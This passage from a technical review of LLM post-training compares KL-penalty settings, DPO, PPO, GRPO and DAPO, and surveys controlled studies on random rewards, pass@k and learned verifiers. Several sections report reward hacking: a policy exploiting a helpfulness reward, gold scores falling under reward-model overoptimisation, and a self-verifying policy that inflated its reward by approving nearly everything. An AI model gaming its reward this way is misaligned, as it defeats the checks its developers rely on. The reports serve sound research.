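which is 1.4 for 10 samples and 2.4 for 30, the range Meta typically used for Llama 3.1. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) describes this as an implicit form of KL regularisation and notes that the risk of reward hacking rises with $n$. These small numbers are not comparable with those from PPO. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning needs a much larger divergence for the same improvement. Best-of-$n$ sampling searches close to the original policy, while each step of reinforcement learning changes the policy left by the step before.

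### The settings in each recipe

The table shows how each recipe keeps its policy close to another model. Where the coefficient is a letter, the row gives the form of the term but not the coefficient's value.

| Recipe and stage | Coefficient | Reference model | Where the term enters |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT, PPO | 0.02 | Two-epoch SFT model | Reward, at each token |
| Llama 2-Chat, PPO | 0.01 or 0.005 | Policy before PPO | Reward |
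| Zephyr, DPO | 0.1 | SFT model | DPO's β |
| Tülu 2, DPO | 0.1 | SFT model | DPO's β |
| Llama 3.1, DPO | 0.1 | SFT model from the same round | DPO's β |
| Nemotron-4, RPO | β, with η = 1 | Checkpoint from the previous run | RPO's β |
| Tülu 3, DPO | 5 | SFT model | DPO's β, divided by response length |
| DeepSeek-R1, GRPO | β | An earlier policy | Loss, as a separate term |
| OLMo 3, reinforcement learning | 0 | None | Nowhere |
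| MiMo-V2-Flash, distillation | 1 | Teacher for the prompt's domain | Advantage, at each token |
| DeepSeek-V4, distillation | One weight per teacher | More than ten teachers | The whole loss |

The recipes' KL coefficients can't be compared directly, because the effect of a coefficient depends on the size of the reward. Tülu 3's checker gave 10 points for a correct answer in RLVR, and DeepSeek's gave 1. In PPO, a coefficient of 0.1 with a 10-point reward has the same effect as 0.01 with a 1-point reward. GRPO removes this dependence by dividing each reward's difference from the group mean by the group's standard deviation. If two of eight answers are right, each right answer has an advantage of +1.73 whether it earns 1 point or 10.

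The penalty's effect also depends on where it enters the objective. Suppose the average log-ratio is 0.01 per token and the response has 10,000 tokens. InstructGPT's method sums the penalty over the tokens, so a coefficient of 0.02 reduces the response's reward by 2.0 points. GRPO, as formulated in *DAPO* (2025), averages both the advantage and the penalty over the tokens. With the same coefficient, the penalty is only 0.0002, compared with an advantage of around 1.

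DPO's β and PPO's β come from the same objective. In theory, if the reward model's scores are on the Bradley–Terry scale, Zephyr's β of 0.1 penalizes drift five times as strongly as InstructGPT's 0.02. But DPO computes its loss only on responses in the dataset, so Zephyr's policy could drift further than its β suggests on text unlike any in its preference pairs.

### How repeated rounds move the reference

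A strict penalty limits the distance from the reference model, but a developer can replace the reference. The exact solution of the KL-penalised objective shows the effect. Starting from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, an ideal first run produces a policy proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}\, e^{r/\beta}$. If that policy becomes the reference for a second run with the same reward, the result is proportional to

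$$\pi_{\text{ref}}\, e^{r/\beta} \times e^{r/\beta} = \pi_{\text{ref}}\, e^{2r/\beta}$$

If a second run uses the first run's policy as its reference and keeps the same reward and β, its ideal solution is the policy that one run would have reached with half the coefficient. Three such runs with β = 0.1 are equivalent to a single run with β = 0.033. Nvidia's three RPO runs on one dataset followed this pattern. Real runs stop short of the ideal solution, so the equivalence is only approximate.

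The KL divergence from the original model can also grow quickly over several rounds of training. Gao and colleagues assume that $d$, the square root of the divergence, adds up over rounds, because it grew roughly in proportion to the number of training steps in their experiments. Under this assumption, six rounds that each reach a divergence of 10 from their starting model would end at a divergence of 360 from the original, since $d$ would be six times as large and the divergence is $d^2$.

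Such a distance is less dangerous if each round also has a new reward model trained on the latest responses. Under the same assumption, and with $p$ and $q$ unchanged from round to round, splitting a total distance $d$ into $k$ rounds gives

$$R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(p - q \log d + q \log k)$$

With the earlier values of 0.6 and 0.2, a policy at $d = 12$ scores 1.24 after one round and 4.56 after four. The benefit comes from the new comparisons, because resetting the reference model while keeping the old reward model only lets the policy go further past its peak. Gao and colleagues did not test the formula, and they expect it to fail when the rounds become very short.

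Meta's recipes moved the reference model less directly. Each version of Llama 2-Chat and each round of Llama 3.1 restarted from the base model, and earlier progress carried over mostly through the training data. For Llama 2-Chat, Touvron and colleagues also applied PPO to the rejection-sampled checkpoint before sampling again, so PPO's changes could reach the next set of examples. No KL term limited the total movement across these rounds.

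### The case for removing the term

In 2025, several groups working on RLVR dropped the KL term. *DAPO*, from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, describes one such recipe, a modified form of GRPO for long reasoning. The team trained the Qwen2.5-32B base model on 17,000 mathematics problems, rewritten so that every answer was an integer. The reward was 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. The model scored 50 on AIME 2024, compared with 47 for DeepSeek's own reinforcement learning run on the same base model, and took half as many training steps.

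*DAPO* argues that the KL penalty is unnecessary when a model is learning to reason at length, because the model has to move far from its initial state. In ordinary RLHF, by contrast, developers want to change a model's behaviour while keeping it close to the initial model. The rule-based reward also supports removing the penalty, because a policy has few ways to get the right integer answer without solving the problem.

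Length also causes a problem when the penalty is part of the reward. *On the Emergence of Thinking in LLMs I* (2025) points out that the expected penalty can only grow as a response gets longer, which could stop a model from learning long reasoning. In the example above, a correct 10,000-token response would earn 1 − 2.0 = −1.0, while a wrong 200-token response with the same drift per token would earn −0.04. DeepSeek made a similar argument for putting the penalty in the loss. Averaging the penalty in the loss largely solves this problem, so length alone is not a reason to remove it from GRPO.

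Removing the penalty also saves memory and computation, because GRPO with a checkable reward then needs no model other than the policy. The weights of a 32-billion-parameter reference model take about 64 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, and the model has to process every response.

However, the evidence that removing the KL penalty improves results is weak. *DAPO* started from plain GRPO, which scored 30 on AIME, and added five other changes one at a time. The largest gain, from 42 to 50, came from discarding prompts whose sampled answers were all correct or all incorrect. The paper reports no pair of runs that differ only in the KL term. Its result shows that long reasoning can be trained without the penalty, but not that the penalty would have made results worse.

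Dr. GRPO, from *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025), also omits the KL penalty, but its main purpose is to correct a bias in GRPO that can make wrong answers progressively longer. GRPO averages the loss over each response's tokens. Each token in a wrong answer with an advantage of −0.58 therefore gets a weight of about −0.0012 if the answer has 500 tokens, and a tenth of that if it has 5,000. *DAPO* similarly reports that very long responses often contained gibberish and repetition that the averaged loss did too little to discourage, so it weights all tokens equally. Some of the drift that a KL penalty might have restrained thus came from the loss, and the developers could correct it there.

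OLMo 3 also dropped the KL penalty, and other models have continued to do so in 2026. *Yuan3.0 Flash* (2026) describes an open multimodal model trained with a version of DAPO. Its developers found that DAPO was unstable on large mixture-of-experts models and that the policy sometimes moved far from the one that had generated the batch. They changed the clipping rather than restoring the KL term. *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) reports another GRPO run without a penalty, for a model that checks mathematical proofs. A language model graded each response to set the reward, from 0 for the wrong verdict to 1 for an exact match.

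### The case for keeping it

*DAPO*'s argument relied on a reward that a program could check, so it doesn't cover that last example. It doesn't cover OLMo 3's general chat responses either, since an LLM judge scores them. A judge can have the same biases as a reward model, and DeepSeek had already seen a policy badly exploit its helpfulness reward. The original reason for a KL penalty still holds for such rewards.

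A checkable reward can also leave much of a response unconstrained. *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) warns that without a KL term, a policy may drift into incoherent or irrelevant output. The paper presents this as a risk rather than an experimental finding, but it is plausible when the reward depends only on the final answer. A KL penalty doesn't always prevent such problems. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero with GRPO's KL term, and the model still mixed languages and became worse at following instructions. DeepSeek fixed the language mixing by adding a reward for language consistency, which targets the problem more directly than a penalty for diverging from an earlier model.

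### Staying close without a penalty

The stronger reply to the worry about drift is that reinforcement learning may limit it even without a KL penalty. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared GRPO without a KL term to SFT on the same prompts. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 assistant on mathematics, science questions or tool use, and a 7-billion-parameter robotics model on picking up a can. They ran dozens of training runs with different settings and compared the two methods at equal performance on the new task. With GRPO, the language models' scores on six unrelated benchmarks, including MMLU and HumanEval, hardly changed. SFT caused substantial losses, which were worst for mathematics.

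To find the cause, the researchers used a much smaller problem, in which a simple network classified images of handwritten digits as even or odd by naming any digit of the right kind. For an image of a 4, for example, 2 was also a correct answer, so many solutions were equally accurate. Suppose that for an image of an even digit, the network starts with 60% on "4", 29% on "2", 1% on "0" and 10% on odd digits. The nearest perfect solution scales up the even digits in proportion and has a KL divergence of 0.11 from the starting distribution. SFT on labels that are always "0" also gives a perfect solution, but with a divergence of 4.6.

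Reinforcement learning tends to find the solution closer to the starting policy because it trains on the policy's own samples. The policy would rarely produce "0", so training reinforces "4" and "2". SFT moves the policy towards the labelled answers, however unlikely they were at first.

Shenfeld and colleagues measured the KL divergence on the new task, averaging over the base model's outputs rather than the policy's. In the small problem, this divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, regardless of the training method. For the language models, it explained 71%. The researchers then calculated the labels that would give perfect accuracy with the least divergence. SFT on those labels caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning, which is good evidence that the divergence matters more than the algorithm.

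*Retaining by Doing* (2025) also attributes the advantage to on-policy data rather than to choices such as the KL term. SFT on examples from the initial policy alone did not give the same protection, but generating new examples at every epoch greatly reduced forgetting.

In *The Path Not Taken*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue that each on-policy update can change the policy only slightly, even without a reference model. In the checkpoints they examined, reinforcement learning left between 36% and 92% of the stored weights unchanged, while SFT left 0.6% to 18.8% unchanged. The share was nearly identical for two models trained on mathematics from the same 8-billion-parameter base, at 79.9% with GRPO and 79.7% with DAPO, which has no KL term. These percentages partly reflect rounding, because the storage format cannot record very small changes, and most of the apparent sparsity disappeared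 at a higher learning rate.

These results don't necessarily contradict *DAPO*'s claim that long-reasoning models diverge greatly from their starting points, because *RL's Razor* is about which solution training finds among those that succeed. If a task requires thousands of tokens of reasoning that the base model seldom writes, even the nearest solution may be far from the base model. Limiting each update doesn't guarantee that the model stays close to its starting point, because thousands of small updates can add up.

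Staying close to the starting model doesn't protect against a bad reward either. Gao and colleagues trained their policies on-policy and mostly without a penalty, and the gold scores still fell. Learning from its own samples can help a model keep old abilities, but it cannot correct a reward model that prefers the wrong outputs. Removing the penalty is therefore much easier to justify when the reward comes from a mathematics checker than when it comes from a model of human preferences.

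### From a starting point to a teacher

The recipes of 2026 brought a log-ratio back for a different purpose. InstructGPT's objective, without its pretraining term, can be set beside the one in *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report*, with the signs arranged to match:

$$\text{InstructGPT:}\quad r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

$$\text{Distillation:}\quad \alpha A_{\text{outcome}} - \log \frac{\pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{teacher}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

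Each objective has a term for the quality of the result and a log-ratio to another model. They differ mainly in where the policy starts. InstructGPT's policy starts as a copy of the reference model, so the log-ratio is initially zero and any change to the policy tends to increase the penalty. If the reward were constant, the starting policy would already be optimal. A distilled student starts some distance from its teacher, so the log-ratio term would move it toward the teacher even without an outcome reward.

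Suppose a policy gives a certain token a probability of 30%. In InstructGPT, the reference model also starts at 30%. If training raises the policy's probability to 80%, the log-ratio becomes log(0.8/0.3) = 0.98, and the reward has to outweigh a deduction of 0.02 × 0.98 = 0.02. In distillation, the teacher might already give the token 80%. The student's log-ratio is then log(0.3/0.8) = −0.98, so the student gains 0.98 when it writes the token, which makes the token more likely. The gain shrinks to zero as the student's probability approaches 80%.

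InstructGPT multiplies its log-ratio by 0.02, so the reward model provides most of the training signal. Xiaomi gives the log-ratio a weight of 1 and adds the outcome reward to it. DeepSeek-V4's distillation loss has no outcome reward, so the teachers' probabilities provide the entire training signal.

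## Experiments that change one ingredient at a time

The published recipes differ in too many ways for their scores to show which ingredient mattered. Between Llama 2-Chat and Llama 3.1, Meta changed the base model, the amount of data, the source of the demonstrations and the training algorithm. Developers also tend to publish the version that worked best, and seldom publish runs in which they changed only one part.

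Tülu 3's tests of its data mixture and DeepSeek's comparison of distillation with reinforcement learning were controlled experiments within a single recipe. Other researchers have run similar experiments on open models, usually small ones, because each question takes several full training runs to answer.

### Random rewards

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) assigned rewards at random to test the assumption that RLVR works because the checker separates right answers from wrong ones. They used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model from Alibaba, and measured its accuracy on MATH-500. Correct rewards raised accuracy by 29.1 percentage points, and random rewards raised it by 21.4. In a post about the work, Shao and colleagues add that rewarding incorrect answers also raised accuracy by at least 15 points.

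Shao and colleagues trace the gain from random rewards, which carry no information about which answers are right, to GRPO's clipping. Clipping affects likely and unlikely tokens differently. Suppose the clip limit is 20% and the policy gives a token a probability of 90%. A high reward leads training to raise that probability, and the upper limit would be 108%, so clipping never stops the increase. A low reward leads training to lower it, but only to 72%. For a token with a probability of 10%, the limits are 12% and 8%, so clipping can stop the push in both directions. Over many random rewards, the updates therefore tend to make already likely tokens more likely instead of canceling out.

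Random and incorrect rewards strengthen habits from pretraining. Qwen2.5-Math, for example, often writes its working as a computer program, although it cannot run the program. These rewards raised the share of such answers from 65% to over 90%. If answers in this style are more often correct, accuracy rises even though the model learned nothing about mathematics from the rewards. Llama 3 and OLMo 2 models often gained nothing from the same rewards.

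Other researchers dispute the clipping explanation. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty rewards, describes two alternatives. One is that the model had already been trained on the test problems. Given 60% of the text of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reconstructed the rest for 54.6% of the problems, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. The other is that stronger models tolerate bad rewards better, regardless of model family. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that clipping under random rewards mainly changes how varied the policy's output is. It also rejects contamination as an explanation of its own results, because its training problems do not appear among the listed sources for Qwen2.5-Math. This doesn't rule out test questions in the pretraining text.

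The starting score may also have been too low. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) repeated the experiment and again found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved while Llama 3.1 8B Instruct gained little or got worse. It also found that Alibaba's chat template sharply reduced the accuracy of the Qwen base models, so part of any gain could come from adapting to the template. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu make a similar criticism of several reinforcement learning papers, including *Spurious Rewards*, after comparing their reported scores with official or standardised ones. They argue that a trained model should at least beat the base model with a few worked examples in its prompt, since adding those requires no training.

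*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) gives the clearest evidence that the base model matters. It compares two checkpoints of the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2, one from the end of main pretraining on 3,896 billion tokens and the other from 5 billion tokens into midtraining. Both learned from the same stored responses with the same random rewards, but the outcomes differed. The difference must therefore come from what the model learned in those 5 billion tokens, about 0.1% of the total.

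*Checking the Checkers* leaves the cause open. But a Qwen2.5-Math model's gain on an old benchmark is poor evidence that a reward works, unless random rewards give a smaller gain in the same set-up. The gains from random rewards largely disappeared on AIME 2025, which is newer than Qwen2.5-Math. *DAPO* and DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter comparison also used Qwen2.5, though not the mathematics version, so their findings may not carry over to Llama either.

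### Many attempts at each problem

If reinforcement learning mostly strengthens existing habits, the base model should solve the same problems given enough attempts. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* using pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts.

Whether a trained model scores higher than its base model can depend on how many attempts each gets per problem. Suppose a base model solves one problem in 10% of attempts and a second in 2%. After training, it solves the first in 90% of attempts and never solves the second. Its average accuracy on a single attempt has risen from 6% to 45%. But with 256 attempts at each problem, the base model will almost certainly solve both, while the trained model will solve only the first.

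Yue and colleagues found that the trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models caught up after tens or hundreds of attempts and then overtook them. This pattern held throughout their tests, which covered Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and Llama 3.1 8B on mathematics, and other models on programming and visual problems. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems in 128 attempts than its trained version did. Two models trained by other groups, one of them with DAPO, were nearly 30% ahead of their base models with one attempt but also fell behind as the number of attempts grew.

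Lucky guesses could explain such a result, since a base model that tries hundreds of times may reach the right number through faulty reasoning. The researchers therefore read the solutions to the hardest GSM8K problems that each model could solve. The base model had at least one valid solution for 24 of its 25 problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. Programming problems are a further check, because a program that passes a full set of tests is seldom a guess.

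DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter distilled model, by contrast, learned from R1's solutions and beat its Qwen base at every number of attempts. But in the small on-policy distillation experiment on AIME, the student solved nothing new. A student that imitates a teacher's text sees solutions it would never have written, but in on-policy distillation it learns from its own text and has to produce those solutions first.

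Yue and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning, as practised in these models, makes good answers more frequent without adding new abilities. Their evidence comes from open models trained with fairly modest compute. Sampling 32 responses per prompt instead of 8 during training helped slightly. They left open whether a model could surpass its base model with much more training.

### Reinforcement learning on unfinished base models

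In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) pretrained their own 1-billion-parameter model because the training histories of finished base models from Meta and Alibaba are unknown. They used 50 billion tokens, a fifth of which were mathematics, and saved checkpoints along the way. From each checkpoint they ran SFT, GRPO with a reward for correct answers, and SFT followed by GRPO, all on the same mathematics problems.

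Reinforcement learning worked surprisingly early in pretraining. After 4 billion tokens, it raised accuracy on GSM8K from about 2% to about 18%. From 10 billion tokens onward, reinforcement learning alone matched the usual sequence of SFT followed by reinforcement learning, without training on any worked solutions. The results at the earliest checkpoints are less reliable than they look, because the researchers left out runs that failed to improve.

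Reinforcement learning helped less on the harder problems of MATH, so the researchers tried two remedies. A base model with 4 billion parameters started from a higher score but gained no more from reinforcement learning than the small model had. Adding 10 billion tokens of mathematics and reasoning text to the small model's pretraining made its gains substantially larger. This changed both the amount and the kind of text, so the improvement can't be attributed to the mathematics alone. Still, the result fits the evidence from OLMo 2, where a small amount of midtraining changed how the model responded to random rewards.

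Bansal and colleagues also argue that reinforcement learning does more than make existing answers more frequent. Applying it directly to a checkpoint raised accuracy with both one attempt and 32, while applying it after SFT raised accuracy with one attempt but slightly lowered it with 32. They attribute the drop to the SFT stage, which had already trained the model on solutions to the same problems and so left less to discover.

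That account does not explain the results of Yue and colleagues, who also applied reinforcement learning directly to base models in their mathematics tests. The two studies may be compatible for other reasons. Bansal and colleagues stopped at 32 attempts, and many of the reversals Yue and colleagues saw appeared only with more attempts. A 1-billion-parameter model partway through pretraining also has more to learn than a finished Qwen2.5 model trained on a great deal of mathematics. Together the studies support the idea that the base model largely determines what reinforcement learning can achieve in mathematics, but they do not establish a fixed limit. Bansal and colleagues say their results still need testing on much larger models.

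### Fourteen preference datasets

*Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2024) is the broadest controlled study of preference training. The researchers started from their own 13-billion-parameter Tülu 2 after SFT and varied the preference data, the algorithm, the reward model and the prompts in turn. They averaged scores over 11 benchmarks, grouped by skill.

For the data, they ran DPO on 14 public datasets. The table shows some of the results.

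| Preference data | Labels from | Pairs | Safety | Instruction-following | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (SFT only) | – | – | 91.8 | 44.2 | 56.8 |
| Chatbot Arena 2024 | People | 34,269 | 58.1 | 50.7 | 51.5 |
| StackExchange | Website votes | 500,000 | 92.6 | 44.6 | 57.8 |
| HelpSteer | People | 9,270 | 92.5 | 45.2 | 58.0 |
| Anthropic's comparisons | People | 158,530 | 93.1 | 45.4 | 58.1 |
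| Nectar | Models | 180,099 | 93.1 | 47.8 | 59.2 |
| UltraFeedback, overall scores | GPT-4 | 60,908 | 92.1 | 51.1 | 60.3 |
| UltraFeedback, averaged scores | GPT-4 | 60,908 | 91.9 | 52.8 | 61.0 |

Models trained on the best and worst datasets had average scores 9.5 points apart. Dataset size mattered little. HelpSteer did as well as Anthropic's dataset with about a seventeenth as many pairs, and half a million pairs from StackExchange raised the SFT model's average by only a point. Votes from Chatbot Arena made the model much less safe, and the researchers suggest this is because its volunteers generally preferred more toxic answers. None of the datasets changed the score for factual knowledge by more than a point, so preference training mostly changed how the model answered.

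Most rows differ in their prompts, responses and labels at once, so the table ranks whole datasets rather than ingredients. The last two rows, however, use the same responses. Averaging GPT-4's separate scores for qualities such as honesty and helpfulness did 0.7 points better than using its single overall score. Further tests on parts of UltraFeedback led Ivison and colleagues to conclude that the quality of the labels matters more than the quality of the responses. The result does not show that AI labels are generally better than human ones, because no two rows compare GPT-4's labels with human labels on the same responses.

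Demonstrations can matter in a similar way. Bansal and colleagues had about 23 correct solutions for each mathematics problem and normally used one of them for SFT. With one solution per problem, SFT gave lower accuracy on a single attempt than reinforcement learning from the later checkpoints. With all 23, SFT alone beat reinforcement learning when the model had 8 or 32 attempts. Because the problems were the same, the gain came from seeing several solutions to each one. Few developers can afford that many good solutions per problem unless a stronger model writes them.

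### Which pairs to label

Labelling usually costs much more than generating responses. A developer could therefore generate many responses to each prompt and pay people to compare only the most informative pairs. Han, Goyal and Ma (2026), in *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?*, worked out how to choose them for DPO. Under their assumptions, the gap between the trained policy and the best possible one is at most

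$$\frac{C}{n}\, \text{tr}\big(I\, \Sigma_D^{\dagger}\big)$$

where $n$ is the number of labels and $C$ is a constant. The matrix $\Sigma_D$ describes how much the chosen comparisons reveal about each of the policy's parameters, and the dagger marks a form of inverse. $I$ describes how much an error in each parameter would change the policy's output, and tr adds up the diagonal of the product. The bound is small when the labels are concentrated where errors matter most.

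Suppose a policy has two independent parameters, and an error in the first matters four times as much as an error in the second. Giving each parameter half of the labels makes the trace 4/0.5 + 1/0.5 = 10. Giving the first parameter two-thirds of them makes it 4/0.667 + 1/0.333 = 9, so the same bound takes 10% fewer labels. The ideal split depends on the policy that training has not yet produced, so Han and colleagues calculate it from the reference model.

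In simulations, this method needed fewer labels than choosing pairs at random. Choosing the responses that the reference model was most likely to write, which are the ones a developer gets by ordinary sampling, did worse than either. The researchers then tested the method on real language models. When they trained GPT-2-large to write positive film reviews with 175 comparisons, the selected pairs gave a higher reward than arbitrary ones at the same KL divergence. They also trained the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia on half or 60% of a pool of 160,800 pairs from Anthropic's data. GPT-4.1, acting as judge, preferred the responses of the model trained on selected pairs at all three sampling temperatures tested.

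Both models are small and old by current standards, and these two tests compared careful selection with an arbitrary choice of pairs, not with another selection method. The experiments support careful selection when labels are scarce, but they don't show how much labeling Meta could have avoided for Llama 2-Chat, which used more than a million comparisons.

### Better reward models and the policies they train

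Ivison and colleagues next trained four reward models, with 13 or 70 billion parameters, on either UltraFeedback alone or a mixture of six datasets. They ran PPO against each one, using the same starting policy and the same UltraFeedback prompts. They also tested each reward model on RewardBench and by using it to pick the best of several responses from the SFT model.

| Reward model | RewardBench | Gain from picking the best response | GSM8K after PPO | Average after PPO |
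|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13B, UltraFeedback | 61.0 | 5.8 | 53.0 | 62.2 |
| 13B, mixture | 79.8 | 7.3 | 51.0 | 61.6 |
| 70B, UltraFeedback | 73.6 | 10.3 | 58.0 | 62.8 |
| 70B, mixture | 73.9 | 9.5 | 51.5 | 61.8 |

The reward model with the highest RewardBench score produced the policy with the lowest average. Testing how well the reward models picked the best response was a better guide. It identified the best reward model for PPO but ranked the second-best one last. The four policies' averages were within 1.2 points of each other, so there was little difference to predict. For a 13-billion-parameter policy, at least, RewardBench was a poor basis for choosing a reward model. Nvidia's RewardBench score of 92.0% is therefore weak evidence of how well its reward model could train a policy.

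A larger reward model raised the GSM8K score by 5 points when trained on UltraFeedback, but by only 0.5 when trained on the mixture. Ivison and colleagues also tried PPO prompts closer to the test questions. These prompts helped improve a single skill, such as mathematics, but had little or no effect on the overall average.

Errors in a learned reward are easier to study on tasks where a program can also determine whether a response is correct. *Soft-SVeRL* (Dash, Clavier and colleagues, 2026) used 56,339 prompts with constraints of the kinds that IFEval tests. A language model turned each prompt into a checklist of yes-or-no questions. A second model, the verifier, then answered each question about the policy's response, and the reward was the share of checklist items that the response passed. If a prompt asks for three bullet points, a mention of Paris and no use of the word "travel", a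 response judged to meet two of these requirements earns 2/3.

The policy was Command R7B, a 7-billion-parameter model from Cohere, which scored 73.9 on IFEval before reinforcement learning. The table gives its score after 200 steps of GRPO with different checklists and verifiers. Both verifiers are open-weight models from OpenAI.

| Checklists written by | GPT-OSS-20B as verifier | GPT-OSS-120B as verifier |
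|---|---|---|
| The starting policy | 75.1 | 81.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 82.4 | 84.0 |
| The dataset's creators (true constraints) | 85.9 | 86.6 |

The rule-based checker, which makes no such errors, gave 87.2. The larger verifier added 5.9 points with the weakest checklists but only 0.7 with the true constraints. An experiment that varied only the verifier could therefore have found a large effect or almost none, depending on which checklists the researchers used. The same caution applies to any study that changes one ingredient while holding the others at a single setting.

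Splitting a prompt into items also helped the weaker verifier more. When GPT-OSS-20B checked requirements one at a time, it approved 87.3% of those that a response had met, but when it judged whole responses, it approved only 47.7% of those that had met every requirement. After 500 training steps, its checklist rewards gave an IFEval score of 84.2, compared with 80.8 for its whole-response verdicts. With GPT-OSS-120B, whole-response verdicts did slightly better, scoring 85.6 compared with 85.0 for checklist rewards.

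Dash and colleagues also let the policy act as its own verifier, which is relevant to DeepSeek-V4's use of its policy as a judge. When the verifier was a fixed copy of the starting policy, the IFEval score did not improve. When the verifier shared the policy's changing parameters, the score fell from 73.9 to 55.1 in 400 steps, because training raised the reward by making the verifier approve nearly everything rather than by improving the responses. The researchers largely prevented this by also training the verifier on labelled examples and penalising approvals of responses that had failed some item. With these safeguards, the score rose to 77.0 in 100 steps. DeepSeek trains V4 to judge as well as write, so its policy may not fail in the same way, but the experiment shows why the judge needs checking against labels from outside the model.

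### A learned verifier against imitation

A developer with a strong model can use it to grade a policy's responses or to write responses for the policy to imitate. Dash and colleagues compared the two approaches on Command R7B. They used GPT-OSS-120B to write the SFT examples for imitation and the weaker GPT-OSS-20B to grade responses for reinforcement learning.

| Training | IFEval | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 |
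|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 73.9 | 87.6 | 35.7 |
| SFT on GPT-OSS-120B's responses | 81.9 | 83.6 | 31.8 |
| RL with GPT-OSS-20B as verifier | 84.2 | 89.6 | 39.3 |

Reinforcement learning did better than SFT on the instructions it trained for, and it avoided the losses that SFT caused in mathematics. *RL's Razor* similarly found that learning from the policy's own samples preserved unrelated skills better than SFT did.

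The 20-billion-parameter verifier worked from checklists that DeepSeek-R1 had written, so the comparison is a little less favourable to reinforcement learning than the sizes of the two models suggest. DeepSeek's own comparison on Qwen2.5-32B found the opposite, with imitation well ahead. The results probably differ because of the tasks, since Command R7B could already satisfy many of the constraints and needed to do so more reliably, while the Qwen model had to learn a style of long reasoning that R1 could demonstrate. Dash and colleagues tested one model on one kind of task, so their result supports learned verifiers for instruction-following rather than for post-training in general.

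### DPO against PPO

In *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) noted that DPO led many academic benchmarks while the companies behind ChatGPT and Claude used PPO. They started from a theoretical weakness of DPO. Any policy that PPO could ideally reach from a set of preferences also minimises DPO's loss, but so do some policies that PPO would rule out.

Their example has three possible responses. The reference model gives the first two a probability of 50% each and never writes the third. The data contain one pair, in which the first response beats the second. If the policy gives these two responses probabilities $a$ and $b$, DPO's loss is

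$$\log\left(1 + \left(\frac{b}{a}\right)^{\beta}\right)$$

which reaches its minimum whenever $b$ is zero, whatever the value of $a$. A policy that writes the first response 10% of the time and the third 90% of the time therefore has a perfect loss, although nobody ever compared the third response with anything. PPO's KL penalty would be infinite for that policy.

Real training starts from the reference model and stops long before the loss reaches its minimum, so the example shows what can happen under DPO, not what usually happens. But in a small simulation with eight prompts and eight responses, DPO raised the probability of one response from 0.11 to 0.23 even though that response was not in the data. On real safety data, DPO performed better when the researchers reduced the mismatch between the preference pairs and the model's own responses.

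Xu and colleagues then compared the algorithms on tasks from dialogue to competitive programming, and PPO did best every time. They particularly credit large batches, normalised advantages, and a reference model that slowly follows the policy instead of staying fixed. Their 34-billion-parameter PPO model solved 22.4% of the problems in a programming contest dataset, compared with 16.4% for DeepMind's AlphaCode. That comparison is between two whole systems, so it provides little evidence about DPO.

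Ivison and colleagues found a smaller advantage. They trained Tülu 2 13B with both algorithms on five datasets, cutting the larger ones to 60,908 pairs.

| Preference data | DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| StackExchange | 56.7 | 57.3 |
| Chatbot Arena 2023 | 54.7 | 55.9 |
| Anthropic's comparisons | 57.8 | 57.9 |
| Nectar | 58.4 | 58.7 |
| UltraFeedback | 61.0 | 62.2 |

PPO beat DPO on all five datasets, by 0.7 points on average. It scored 2.9 points higher on coding, 2.3 higher on safety and 1.3 higher on reasoning, but 2.5 lower on truthfulness. The PPO models wrote out their working on mathematics problems far more often, which may explain the gain in reasoning. The dataset mattered much more than the algorithm, since the best and worst datasets were 6.3 points apart under DPO alone.

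Developers of larger models have reported the opposite. Meta said DPO did better than PPO for Llama 3.1, and Tülu 3's developers got their best results from length-normalised DPO. These reports may still be consistent with the controlled studies. PPO has more settings to get wrong, and Xu and colleagues found that its performance depended heavily on a few of them. Meta also trained mainly on comparisons of responses from its latest models, and Tülu 3 included responses from its own SFT model, so both reduced the mismatch that had hurt DPO. The controlled results indicate that PPO is somewhat better on fixed public datasets, for models of 13 to 34 billion parameters, when the developer has the time to tune it and the extra compute it needs.

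### Fresh samples and the choice of algorithm

*Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (2024), from Google DeepMind, compares online algorithms, which sample from the current policy as PPO does, with offline ones, which learn from a fixed dataset as DPO does. It finds that online algorithms perform clearly better. The researchers then tested possible reasons, including that the offline data cover too few kinds of response or are of lower quality, but neither convincingly explained the gap by itself.

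They also found that offline training made policies better at telling which of two responses was preferred but worse at writing good ones, while online training did the reverse. This is possible because DPO's loss depends only on the gap between the two responses, so a policy can learn to rank them while becoming less likely to write either. The result supports collecting responses as training proceeds, which Meta did between rounds and PPO does at every step.

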